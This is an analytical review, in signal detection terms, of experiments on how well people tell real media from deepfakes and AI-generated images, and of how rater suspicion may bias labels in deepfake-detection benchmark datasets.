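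The other five groups saw the same kind of clips, but software had exaggerated the flaws in the deepfakes until the faces rippled and warped. These fakes were easy to spot, with a d′ of about 3.8. Cutting their share from 50% to 20% raised c only from 0.13 to 0.22, and the hit rate stayed at 95%. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the correction for perfect scores pushes c upwards when there are few fakes. The contrast with the ordinary deepfakes supports the idea that expectations matter more when items are hard to judge. In Layher and colleagues' memory experiment, however, the shift was about the same for hard and easy items.

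Josephs and colleagues also made the task harder in other ways, which mostly reduced d′. When people had to count digits at the same time, d′ fell to 1.03 and c barely moved. Two-second clips lowered d′ to 1.04 and raised c slightly, to 0.11. Heavy compression lowered d′ the most, to about 0.67 when calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates of 66% and 40%. The paper's appendix lists 4.57, which must be a misprint. A drop in the hit rate can therefore come from poor viewing conditions or a stricter criterion. The false-alarm rate helps to tell them apart, since it rose when the picture was bad and fell when deepfakes were rare.

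### More fabrications, without feedback

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked 1,006 people to judge 20 short speeches each by Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Each speech appeared as a transcript, a silent video with subtitles, a sound recording or a video with sound. Some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches among the 20, and the others saw 16. The researchers did not tell participants the share and revealed the right answers only at the end, so participants judged the speeches without feedback, as labelling teams usually do.

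Groh and colleagues report in their abstract that the base rate had no statistically significant effect on discernment. This is true of overall accuracy, but people in the group that saw four times as many fabrications were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones (p < 0.001 for both). H and F were therefore both lower in this group, which means its members were more inclined to answer "real".

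This is the pattern of a criterion shift, but in the opposite direction to the one that would suit the base rate. Groh and colleagues did not calculate c, but we can estimate the shift from average accuracy across the four formats, which was about 65%. If accuracy was similar for real and fabricated speeches, c was about 0.18 higher in the group with many fabrications, and d′ was almost the same in both groups.

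Under the same assumption, people called about 9 of 20 speeches fake when 4 were fabricated, and about 11 of 20 when 16 were. Estimates based on these labels would put the share of fabricated speeches at 45% and 56%, when the true shares were 20% and 80%. Most of this compression comes from ordinary errors, which pull any estimate towards the middle when people are only moderately accurate. The criterion shift added to it, since a fixed criterion would have given counts of about 8 and 12.

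Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect a very high share of fakes, so they avoid answering "fake" too often. This fits the idea that people without feedback monitor how often they give each answer. It also fits Levari and colleagues' finding that people counted a narrower range of dots as blue when blue dots became more common.

Participants may also have got used to synthetic voices, which all the fabricated recordings used. Each new speech, real or fabricated, would then seem less artificial by comparison. In signal detection terms, both bell curves would move to the left while the cut-off stayed in place. H and F would fall exactly as they do when the cut-off moves to the right, so they can't show which explanation is correct. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that 80% of the speeches are fabricated. If people were reluctant to call speeches fabricated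 because they expected fewer fakes, the effect should disappear, but if they had got used to synthetic voices, it should remain.

Differences in speech difficulty are a less likely explanation. People who saw 16 fabrications saw every one in the pool, while the others saw a random four, so the average difficulty was the same. Accuracy did not change detectably as people worked through the 20 speeches, but this is weak evidence about when the shift began. The shift's effects on accuracy for real and fabricated speeches partly cancel, so a shift that grew during the session would have changed overall accuracy by only a couple of points.

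The experiments by Groh and colleagues and by Josephs and colleagues found opposite effects of rare fakes. When fakes were rare, people became stricter about saying "fake" in the experiment with feedback and less strict in the one without. Feedback is the most plausible explanation for the difference, because it reversed the effect in the same way when people judged dots and shapes. But the two deepfake experiments also differed in their material, share of fakes and session length, and neither varied the feedback. A direct test would use the same deepfakes with and without feedback.

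### Suspicion that nobody asked for

In another experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 200 people ten speeches each and asked only what came to mind, not whether the speeches were authentic. They also showed everyone an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses changed shape, and randomized whether it came before or after the speeches. Three of the researchers then noted whether each comment expressed a suspicion that the speech was fabricated.

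Seeing the obvious deepfake first raised the share of speeches that drew suspicion by 6.3 percentage points for real speeches (p = 0.001) and by 7.4 points for fabricated ones, though the second increase just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). These increases are large because few people voiced suspicion at all. In the formats for which the paper gives a figure, 5–9% of comments on real speeches expressed suspicion. The early deepfake must have raised that share from around 3% to around 10%. Together with the figures for fabricated speeches, this suggests that the criterion c fell by roughly 0.4.

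Suspicion of real speeches rose about as much as suspicion of fabricated ones, and only the increase for real speeches was statistically clear. Groh and colleagues cite this result as support for research in which teaching people about manipulation techniques improved their discernment, but these numbers don't show such an improvement.

The three readers also differed in their criteria for suspicion. Two found it in 11% of the comments and the third in 22%. They disagreed most about comments on transcripts, where someone who wrote that they were not sure Biden had said something could be expressing suspicion or using a figure of speech. Groh and colleagues used the majority verdict, which limits the influence of the reader who found suspicion most often.

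Material presented with an item can also make people less suspicious. In a fourth experiment, 206 people heard real speeches by the two presidents and versions in which an actor read the same words, and judged whether each voice was the president's or an actor's. With sound alone, they identified 85% of the actors' recordings and mistook 24% of the real ones for an actor's. When the researchers added the genuine video, these figures fell to 75% and 16%. d′ was about 1.7 in both cases, but c rose from −0.17 to +0.17, meaning that people were more willing to accept a voice as the president's. The video was genuine with both voices, so it gave no clue to which was which.

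### Warnings about deepfakes

News reports and public campaigns often warn people about deepfakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a short warning of this kind. It stated that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not state that the video below it was fake.

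In their first experiment, 1,396 participants each watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group also saw the warning. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the video was fake. Without the warning, people could not tell the real video from the deepfake.

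The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. These increases are about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, equivalent to a c about 0.4 lower. The larger increase for the real video would also imply a slightly lower d′, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The warning made people more suspicious without making them any better at recognising the deepfake. More people dropped out of the group that saw the real video without a warning than out of the others, but the effect remained even under the worst assumptions about the missing answers.

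The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney. In a 2002 debate he had promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for a Republican. Ternovski and colleagues showed the genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew Romney's party. Without a warning, 24.2% agreed that it was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% with the warning. The warning also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. This experiment had no fake version, so it provides only a false-alarm rate. If d′ did not change, c fell by 0.2 to 0.3, depending on whether one uses the average ratings or the share who agreed.

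Participants could also neither agree nor disagree, so the results show which answers changed. For the first experiment's deepfake, the warning reduced the share who thought the video was genuine from 43.7% to 25.7%. A rise in the undecided share, from 32.1% to 38.9%, accounted for some of the difference. For the Romney clip, the undecided share fell from 45.9% to 40.6%, while the share calling it a deepfake rose. If a labelling project discarded "not sure" answers, the same warning would therefore cause it to lose more items in the first case and collect more false "AI" labels in the second.

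These experiments show that a warning can lower the criterion, but they probably overstate the effect of general news about deepfakes on a labelling team. The warning appeared directly above the video, so people might reasonably have concluded that this video in particular was suspect. They also answered within minutes. Ternovski and colleagues note that the effect might fade with time, or build up because people hear many such warnings.

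In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed people in the United Kingdom five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, four genuine and one a high-quality deepfake. They warned 365 participants beforehand that at least one video was a deepfake, and afterwards asked them which. Only 21.6% of these participants chose just the deepfake. Of those who chose a single video, 60.7% chose a genuine one.

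Participants who chose one video found the deepfake in 39.3% of cases, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing, since four of the five videos were genuine. A rater with a d′ of about 0.7 would do equally well. The overall success rate was 21.6%, but success required the right verdict on all five videos. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time, independently, would manage this only 11.6% of the time.

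Another 45% of the warned participants chose more than one video. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people more sceptical of all the videos. That is possible, but "at least one" allows for several, and no unwarned group answered the same question. Two other groups watched without a warning and then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. This question differs too much from the one the warned group answered for the results to be compared, so the experiment cannot show how far the warning moved c.

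Among unwarned participants, those who already knew about deepfakes were 14.4 percentage points more likely to report something "out of the ordinary" when every video was genuine, but they were not clearly better at noticing a deepfake when there was one. Younger people showed the same pattern more strongly. This looks like a lower criterion without a higher d′. However, people who know about deepfakes may differ from others in many ways, and "out of the ordinary" covers more than AI.

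### Stating the share of fakes

The most direct test would be to tell different groups of raters that different shares of the items are AI-generated, then show every group the same items. *Represented but misread* did this with language models, but comparable experiments on people judging AI media are hard to find. Researchers more often give everyone the same figure. In their first experiment, Groh and colleagues told 501 people, correctly, that half the speeches were fabricated. For videos with sound, participants correctly identified 87% of the fabrications and 85% of the real speeches, an almost neutral c of −0.05. Knowing the share may have kept them neutral, but they also received feedback, and the experiment had no comparison group that was given a different figure.

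The share of fakes that raters are told to expect can also be wrong. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated*, a news report on PsyPost, describes a study in which researchers falsely told participants that half of the faces were fake. The report lists this as a limitation because it may have pushed participants towards calling faces AI-generated. A project that tells raters what share to expect should record that figure with the labels, since it could affect every verdict.

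### Impostor bias

*GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "impostor bias" for a systematic tendency to question whether images, audio and video are authentic and to assume that AI made them. The paper focuses mainly on forensic work, where this assumption could lead to a false accusation. In signal detection terms, someone with this bias has a negative c.

In a later study, *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*, Casu and others tested 746 people using five versions of a questionnaire with real and AI-generated images. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%, so most people did little better than guessing. The researchers say they confirmed impostor bias through "a consistent pattern of higher doubt for AI-generated images".

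However, an unbiased person who could partly tell AI images from real ones would also doubt the AI images more, so greater doubt about AI images is not evidence of impostor bias. The bias that Casu and colleagues defined in 2023 would appear as frequent doubt about real images. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show the direction of a bias either. On a set that is half AI, someone who calls 30% of the images in each class "AI" scores 50%, and so does someone who calls 80% of each class "AI", although the first leans towards "real" and the second strongly towards "AI". The study is good evidence that people found these images hard to classify, but it does not establish whether they lean towards "real" or "AI".

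### Training on examples of fakes

Training usually aims to raise d′, but the training examples can also shift the criterion. Kamali and colleagues review several studies in which people learned to look for flaws in AI-generated faces. In one, training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. Other studies, including one with "super-recognisers" (people exceptionally good at recognising faces), found the same combination. Since hits rose much more than false alarms, the trainees probably became better at telling the faces apart, but they also became readier to say "AI".

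Kamali and colleagues gave 32 intelligence analysts a lesson that could easily have had this effect, because it contained 50 AI images and only seven real ones. The real images showed ordinary faults, such as compression marks and poor focus, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. The clear rise in d′ and the small change in c suggest that the imbalance did little harm. If the analysts had assumed that 88% of the test images were AI-generated, as in the lesson, their criterion would have moved more than ten times as far, according to the formula. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest shift.

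Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose 14.2 percentage points on real images and only 4 points on AI images. If c moved towards "AI", these gains cannot be the effect of the lesson, because such a large fall in false alarms would have moved c towards "real". The conflict comes from how they calculated the effect. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another afterwards, and the other half judged the sets in reverse order. The reported effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements, but both groups took the lesson. If it helped them equally and the two sets were equally hard, this difference would be zero however well the lesson worked.

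Averaging the two groups' improvements removes the difference in difficulty between the sets. One group gained 6 points on AI images and lost 4 on real ones, and the other gained 10 on both. The average gains were about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, which closely match the published changes in d′ and c. The lesson therefore seems to have improved discrimination without making the analysts worse on real images, but most of the gain was on AI images. The reported gain of nearly 40 points on portraits comes from the same kind of comparison, so it may largely reflect a difference between the two sets of portraits.

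### Which manipulations moved the criterion

A positive change in the table is a move towards "real", and a negative one is a move towards "AI".

| Manipulation | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes cut from 50% to 20%, with feedback (Josephs and colleagues) | +0.49 | None detected |
| Fabrications raised from 20% to 80%, without feedback (Groh and colleagues) | About +0.2 | Probably little |
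| Genuine video added to a voice (Groh and colleagues) | +0.34 | Almost none |
| Obvious deepfake shown first (Groh and colleagues) | About −0.4 | Unclear |
| Warning above a fictional politician's video (Ternovski and colleagues) | About −0.4 | None detected |
| Warning above the Romney clip (Ternovski and colleagues) | −0.2 to −0.3, if d′ was constant | Not measurable |
| Statement that at least one of five videos is fake (Lewis and colleagues) | Not measurable | Not measurable |
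| Lesson with 50 AI and 7 real images (Kamali and colleagues) | −0.12, not significant | +0.36 |

The cautious and suspicious raters' criteria differ by 0.58, so none of these manipulations would fully turn one rater into the other. Lowering the cautious rater's criterion by 0.4 would still raise H from 60% to about 74% and F from 20% to about 33%. On the invented platform where 10% of items are AI-generated, the share labelled "AI" would rise from 24% to 37%.

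## Whether raters have become more suspicious over time

Warnings can make people more willing to say "AI" for at least a few minutes. Years of news about AI content might have had the same effect on raters in general. If so, labels from 2026 would contain more false "AI" verdicts than labels from 2021. The published studies only partly support this. In 2021 and 2022, people clearly leaned towards "real". Several studies since 2024 have found almost no lean either way, but few have found people leaning towards "AI". The studies also differ in so many other ways that the change may have little to do with suspicion.

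### Worry about fakes

*Is this real?*, an article on deepfake detection by people and machines, cites a national survey in which 63% of Americans thought that made-up or altered images and videos cause a great deal of confusion about current events. People who think so may still take a particular photograph at face value. A survey that doesn't show respondents any real or AI-generated items can't measure their hit rate (H) or false-alarm rate (F), so it can't measure their criterion (c).

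Asking people which answer they lean toward doesn't solve the problem. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged pictures of everyday life and another judged pictures of special scenarios. Asked afterwards which answer they preferred when they could not decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the special-scenario group chose "AI".

Yet the special-scenario group had recognised only 40% of the AI images. A negative c requires H and F to add up to more than 1, so this group leaned towards "AI" only if it also called more than 60% of the real images "AI", which would be worse than guessing. More likely, these people seldom felt undecided, or did not do what they later said they would.

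### The early lean towards "real"

Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, told 210 people that each of the 16 short videos they would watch had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. Participants had to answer questions about these instructions before starting. They still called 67.4% of the videos authentic, and 14 participants called every video authentic. The average d′ was 0.48 and the average c was +0.52.

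Köbis and colleagues suggest that people may have kept using the base rate from everyday life, where nearly all videos are authentic. But participants could lean this strongly toward answering "authentic" without believing that deepfakes are rare. At a d′ of 0.48, a criterion of +0.52 is optimal for someone who expects 44% of the videos to be deepfakes. People usually shift their criterion less than is optimal, so the typical participant may have expected less than 44%, though not necessarily a very low percentage.

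The experiment also tested whether worry about deepfakes changes people's answers. One group first read a text about the harm deepfakes could do, then called an average of 10.4 of the 16 videos authentic, compared with 11.0 in the control group. That corresponds to a fall in c of about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But with only 64 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a shift of nearly 0.3.

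The lean also appeared in media other than video. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each person rated recordings, faces or news articles on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Half the items were machine-generated, but participants did not know the proportion.

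If every rating on the human side of the scale counts as "real" and all others count as "AI", c is positive for all three media in all three countries, ranging from +0.16 for recordings in China to +0.71 for faces in the United States. These values probably understate the raters' lean toward "real", because "unsure" ratings are counted as "AI".

Participants in *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) showed a smaller bias toward answering "real". They recognised 66.9% of real images and mistook 44.2% of AI images for real, which gives a d′ of 0.58 and a c of +0.15.

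*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with a total of 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time and did better on real faces than on fake ones, as they would if they tended to answer "real". Both results varied with the year of publication, but also with the quality of the study, the type of deepfake and the way people gave their answers, so the year alone may not explain the differences.

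### Closer to neutral

Two large online quizzes from 2024 showed almost no lean towards either answer. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed one week of a Microsoft quiz, with about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 people. Players recognised 63% of the AI images and about 60% of the real ones, so c was about −0.04. Two thirds of the images were AI-generated. A player who knew this and wanted the highest score should have had a c of about −1.2, so the actual players either didn't notice the imbalance or didn't act on it.

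The other quiz ran at Northwestern University. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, report that visitors recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones, which gives a c of −0.03. The analysis excluded 72 images that more than 90% of people had judged correctly, of which 68 were AI-generated and four were real. This lowered H and raised F very slightly, so c would have been slightly more negative with those images included.

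The Northwestern researchers also found that people called 63% of the images "fake" at the start of the quiz, which they describe as a bias that faded after a few images. The figure is hard to interpret because about 75% of the images in the pool were AI-generated, and the website did not balance real and AI-generated images for the first months. At the quiz's overall hit and false-alarm rates, people shown a random selection from this pool would call about 64% of the images "fake" even if they were no more suspicious than usual. The decline after the first few images does suggest some initial suspicion, unless the mix of images also changed during a session.

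Studies from 2025 and 2026 found a similar balance. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 Americans silent videos of everyday scenes for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). The average d′ was 0.66 and the average c was +0.02, which is not clearly different from zero. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found a c of +0.05 among 165 people judging pictures of men and women. The viewers in Runway's test and the adults who judged portraits for Kim and colleagues were just as neutral.

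In Xue and colleagues' study, the average c was neutral, but individual values varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the values followed a bell curve, about a fifth of participants were at least as ready to say "AI" as the suspicious rater, whose c is −0.29. But each person judged only nine videos of each kind, so chance accounts for roughly half the variance in c.

Other recent studies still found a lean towards "real". Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, had 785 people judge news items, social media posts and phishing messages, some of which combined text with pictures. People could tell AI content from human content fairly well (average d′ = 1.64), but they leaned towards "human", especially on social media posts. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, 110 participants leaned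 towards "real" (c = +0.51). Their d′ was −0.50, which means the AI faces looked more real to them than the real ones did.

People who chatted with undisclosed AI teammates in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* also leaned towards "human". The paper describes the lean as slight because β was 1.065, close to its neutral value of 1. But β equals e^(d′c), where c measures the lean, so when d′ is only 0.12, β stays near 1 almost regardless of c. The published hit and false-alarm rates, 31.7% and 27.6%, give a c of +0.54. These rates count "not sure" answers as "human", but c is still +0.37 when those answers are excluded.

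| Study | Date | Items | d′ | c | False-alarm rate F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Published 2021 | Deepfake videos | 0.48 | +0.52 | 25% |
| Frank and colleagues | June–September 2022 | Recordings, faces, articles | −0.25 to 0.51 | +0.16 to +0.71 | 23–42% |
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Published 2023 | Images | 0.58 | +0.15 | 33% |
| Kamali and colleagues (Northwestern quiz) | February–June 2024 | Images of people | 1.35 | −0.03 | 26% |
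| Roca and colleagues (Microsoft quiz) | August 2024 | Images | 0.57 | −0.04 | About 40% |
| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | Published 2025 | Faces | −0.50 | +0.51 | 42% |
| Xue and colleagues | November 2025 | AI-generated videos | 0.66 | +0.02 | About 37% |
| Pavão | Published December 2025 | Images of people | 0.19 | +0.05 | 44% |
| Runway | Published January 2026 | AI-generated videos | 0.36 | +0.02 | 42% |
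| *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* | Published 2026 | Text conversations | 0.12 | +0.54 | 28% |

Some of these values are averages over individuals, and others come from pooled answers, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Different items can look like a different criterion

Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, it changes whenever one of the curves moves, even if the cut-off stays put. If real photographs come to look 0.3 units more AI-like, their curve moves 0.3 to the right, which brings the curves closer together and lowers d′ by 0.3. The midpoint moves 0.15 to the right, so c falls by 0.15.

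For the cautious rater, the false-alarm rate (F) would rise from 20% to 29% while the hit rate (H) stayed at 60%. Measured sensitivity (d′) would fall from 1.10 to 0.80, and the criterion (c) would fall from +0.29 to +0.14. An analyst who looked only at c would conclude that the rater had become more suspicious.

Some real photographs look very artificial. Only three of the thousand or so images in the Microsoft quiz fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real. The hardest showed American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter, and only 12.6% of players recognised it as real. A study that happened to include more photographs like this would report a lower c.

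Roca and colleagues suspect that people have learned to associate AI with an over-refined, studio-like style. If so, a polished portrait that looked merely professional in 2021 may now look AI-generated.

Better generators have the opposite effect. If AI images become 0.3 units more realistic and nothing else changes, d′ falls by 0.3 and c rises by 0.15. Hemon-Hildgen and Kam (2026) report what may be an extreme case in *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. Their 130 participants could spot AI images with visible flaws, but d′ was about 0 for highly realistic ones, and the criterion shifted strongly towards "human". The researchers propose that people look for flaws and assume a human author when they find none.

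A fixed cut-off would produce the same shift. Suppose flawed AI images average 2 units above real photographs, realistic AI images average the same as real photographs, and the rater says "AI" to anything more than 1 unit above that shared average. The rater calls 84% of the flawed images "AI" but only 16% of the realistic ones, the same share as for real photographs. The computed c is 0 for the flawed images and +1 for the realistic ones, although the rater's cut-off has not moved.

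The best evidence for growing suspicion comes from the video studies by Köbis and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. c was 0.49 lower in the later study. The AI videos in that study were slightly easier to spot, but with a fixed cut-off this would have lowered c by only 0.09. The remaining drop means the cut-off was about 0.4 units closer to the peak of the curve for real videos. Either people needed less evidence to say "AI", or the real videos looked more artificial to them.

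The two studies used very different videos and participants, though. Köbis and colleagues took clips from a set that was especially hard for AI classifiers, and most of their participants were British. Xue and colleagues tested Americans on scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, paired with public footage, and chose the clips partly by their difficulty in a pilot test.

Differences between groups of people can be as large as the apparent change over time. Frank and colleagues showed the same 16 real and 16 synthetic faces to people in three countries in the same summer. For these faces, c was +0.71 in the United States and +0.28 in China. A researcher who tested Americans one year and Chinese people the next would have seen c fall by more than 0.4, even if neither country had changed. Some of the gap may come from the translation or from different ways of using the rating scale.

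The setting probably matters too. The Microsoft game was called "Real or Not Quiz", so anyone who opened it was already thinking about fakes. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, researchers tried to imitate a social media feed, with images, sound and video on many subjects. Their 1,276 participants were right on 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of synthetic ones, which gives a c of about +0.33. The people with undisclosed AI teammates had even less reason to be suspicious while chatting, and they leaned even more towards "human".

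The false-alarm rate F is calculated only from the real items, so unlike c, it doesn't depend directly on how good the fakes are. It was 25% in Köbis and colleagues' study and between 37% and 44% in several recent ones. But F does depend on how hard the task is. A neutral rater with a d′ of 0.2 calls 46% of real items "AI", while one with a d′ of 2 calls 16% "AI". The adults in Kim and colleagues' study had an F of 14% because they found the portraits easy. If the items get harder and raters stay neutral, F will rise even though the raters are no more suspicious than before.

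Conversely, a low hit rate can make raters seem more trusting than they are. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants without training caught only about 30% of synthetic faces, but their average d′ of about −0.5 implies that they also called about half of the real faces synthetic. On these figures, c was only about +0.25 to +0.3, and the hit rate was low mainly because the synthetic faces looked so real.

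### The same items in different years

A decisive test would show the same items to comparable people in different years, with the same question, instructions and stated share of AI items. It would need new participants each year, because people who had seen the items before might remember them.

H and F would then help to separate the explanations. If the cautious rater's cut-off fell by 0.3, F would rise from 20% to 29% and H from 60% to 71%. If real photographs had come to look 0.3 units more AI-like, F would also rise to 29%, but H would stay at 60%. A rise in H alone would mean that people had learned to recognise the flaws of older generators. H and F would both rise if all images had come to look more artificial to people, so they could not distinguish that change from a lower cut-off.

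No full test of this kind appears to have been published. The closest is a comparison in the study of familiar faces, which reused 96 real photographs from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid. Participants in that experiment judged these photographs correctly 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the new participants. F therefore fell from 49% to 42%, equivalent to a cut-off about 0.2 units higher.

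This result is the opposite of growing suspicion, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the two experiments used the same real photographs with different fakes and different kinds of participants. People's standard for judging a photograph real may depend on the fakes they see with it.

Existing quiz records might provide a better answer. Microsoft's game had logged more than 82,500 sessions by the time Roca and colleagues wrote their paper, but they analysed only one week of them. If the images stayed the same, the other sessions could show whether H and F changed from month to month. The players might also have changed, though, since a news story about AI could attract a different crowd.

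The Northwestern researchers have released all 749,828 responses that visitors to their website gave between February and August 2024. They added and removed images during that time, so a fair comparison of early and late responses would have to use only the images shown throughout. It would also have to account for the website's switch in May to showing equal numbers of real and AI images. The comparison would still cover less than seven months.

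Researchers could also repeat a recent study. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) would be convenient because it dates both its portraits, made with models available in July 2025, and its judgements, collected from August 2025 onwards. Its authors call AI detection a moving target and describe their results as a time-stamped snapshot.

Repeating Xue and colleagues' experiment with about 160 new participants and the same videos would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in c, assuming c varied as much between individuals as it did in 2025. The participants would have to come from the same recruitment service, with the same quotas for age, gender and race.

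Items reused from an older test should not have become famous since it was first run. Visitors to the Northwestern quiz could report having seen an image before, and did so for 2% of their judgements, most often for a real portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. The researchers excluded those judgements, and anyone repeating an older test would need to do the same.

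## Where human judgement enters evaluation datasets

If raters have become more suspicious, this affects a benchmark for AI detectors only if human judgement was used to make it. Some makers avoid the problem by recording the real items and generating the fakes themselves. Others collect media online and have people label it. In a few datasets, the makers know which items are real and which are fake, but people's verdicts decide which items are included.

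### Labels by construction

In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid describe a set of talking-head videos for which they controlled the source of both the real and the fake videos. They paid 500 people to record themselves on their own equipment, answering at least 32 prompts each. From these recordings they generated deepfakes with 14 video engines and three voice-cloning services, for example by swapping the faces of similar-looking participants. The set has 16,043 real videos and 14,005 deepfakes, and each label records how the video was made.

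The makers still had to decide what to keep. They removed recordings that broke the instructions and used software to discard failed fakes, including some in which the eyes stayed shut and others in which the engine had returned the original video unchanged. If kept, an unchanged video would have been a real item labelled "AI", but because of faulty software, not suspicion. No label was determined by a rater's verdict of "real" or "AI".

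*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset made the same way with many more generators. The benchmark is a joint project of Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS. Its generated part includes 250 images from each of 43 image generators and 250 voice clips from each of 40 audio methods, plus three altered versions of every clip.

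These labels are as safe as DeepSpeak's, but the generated part contains no real items, so it can measure only a detector's true-positive rate. A detector that classified everything as AI would score 100%. A false-positive rate has to come from the benchmark's other part, a collection of real-world cases that experts labelled.

### What people submit

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a dataset of 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that circulated in 2024. Some items came from users of a deepfake-detection platform who found them suspect, and others from posts flagged by members of Community Notes, the programme in which users of the social network X add context to posts. So someone had usually suspected an item before it was labelled.

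On the invented platform, 10% of items are AI-generated. Suppose its users submit every item they would call "AI". If they change from cautious raters to suspicious ones, nine in ten of the extra items they submit are real. The share of AI-generated items among all submissions therefore falls from 25% to 18%, even if experts label every submission correctly.

Collecting items through user submissions also makes a dataset harder, because its real items are the ones that looked artificial to somebody. Across the whole platform, the average AI item looks 1.10 units more AI-like than the average real one. If how AI-like an item looks depends only on the item, the gap shrinks to 0.34 among the cautious users' submissions and 0.48 among the suspicious users'. A detector that relies on the same visible signs as people would do much worse on either set than on the platform as a whole.

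Open-source detectors had an area under the ROC curve 45 to 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024 than on the older datasets their developers had used. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 paper attributes the drop to the age and artificiality of those datasets. People's tendency to submit media they find suspicious could also explain some of the drop, though probably less than the example suggests, since people also submit media to try out a tool or to confirm what they already know.

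Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on items from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political fakes and authentic media that someone has called fake. Their test set has 214 fake images and only 18 real ones, so misclassifying one real image raises a detector's false-positive rate by 5.6 percentage points. Because someone had called each real image fake, the rate may not apply to other photographs.

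### How people decide the labels

The labellers of Deepfake-Eval-2024 marked an image as fake if a fact-checker had confirmed AI manipulation, or if they saw at least three "AI traits" from a list. The list included waxy skin, merged fingers, misspelled signs and unlikely scenes. The instructions set the number of traits, but labellers still had to decide whether skin was waxy or merely smooth, so a more suspicious labeller would find a third trait more often.

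Labellers ran a reverse image search only when an image's visible traits had not settled whether it was real. They could therefore label an image "fake" on looks alone, while most images labelled "real" had to pass the search first. A labeller might have called a heavily retouched portrait photo fake without looking for the original.

When a search led to a social media post, labellers were instructed to read the comments for clues and mark the image as fake if commenters pointed out flaws in it. These labels therefore depend partly on the commenters' criteria. If the public becomes quicker to call images AI-generated, some labels could change even if the labellers are as careful as before.

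Another rule reflects a belief about the base rate. Labellers marked a face swap as fake if it dated from 2023 or later and as "unknown" if it was older, so two swaps that look equally artificial can get different labels. The rule may well be sensible, since AI tools had become much easier to use by 2023. But it works the same way as suspicion, because the labeller expects more AI and so accepts weaker evidence.

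Labellers called an audio-only clip fake if at least two detection models gave it a probability above 80% of being fake and there was another reason for doubt, such as a synthetic-sounding voice. Detectors similar to those models will tend to agree with the labels even when the labels are wrong. The best commercial audio detector reached 89% accuracy, and the dataset's makers suspect that their labelling method raised this figure.

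The makers also compare detectors with human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or higher. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which for media without provenance have to come from fact checks or other people's verdicts. If two analysts have the same low criterion, they will agree on many of the same false alarms, and their agreement will look like accuracy. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence than human accuracy measured in an experiment with known fakes.

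Lin and colleagues had ten professional annotators judge each item by its appearance and context, without looking anything up. Researchers who specialise in political deepfakes then reviewed the labels using fact checks and other evidence whenever fewer than eight annotators had called an item fake or at least one had called it real.

This rule protects well against a general lean towards "fake". If ten people each had the suspicious rater's false-alarm rate of 40% and made their mistakes independently, all ten would call a real picture fake about one time in 10,000. But mistakes cluster on particular pictures. In the Microsoft quiz, 87% of players misjudged the photograph of American troops with frozen helicopter blades. Ten players picked at random would all get it wrong about a quarter of the time, and the specialists would then have no reason to look at it.

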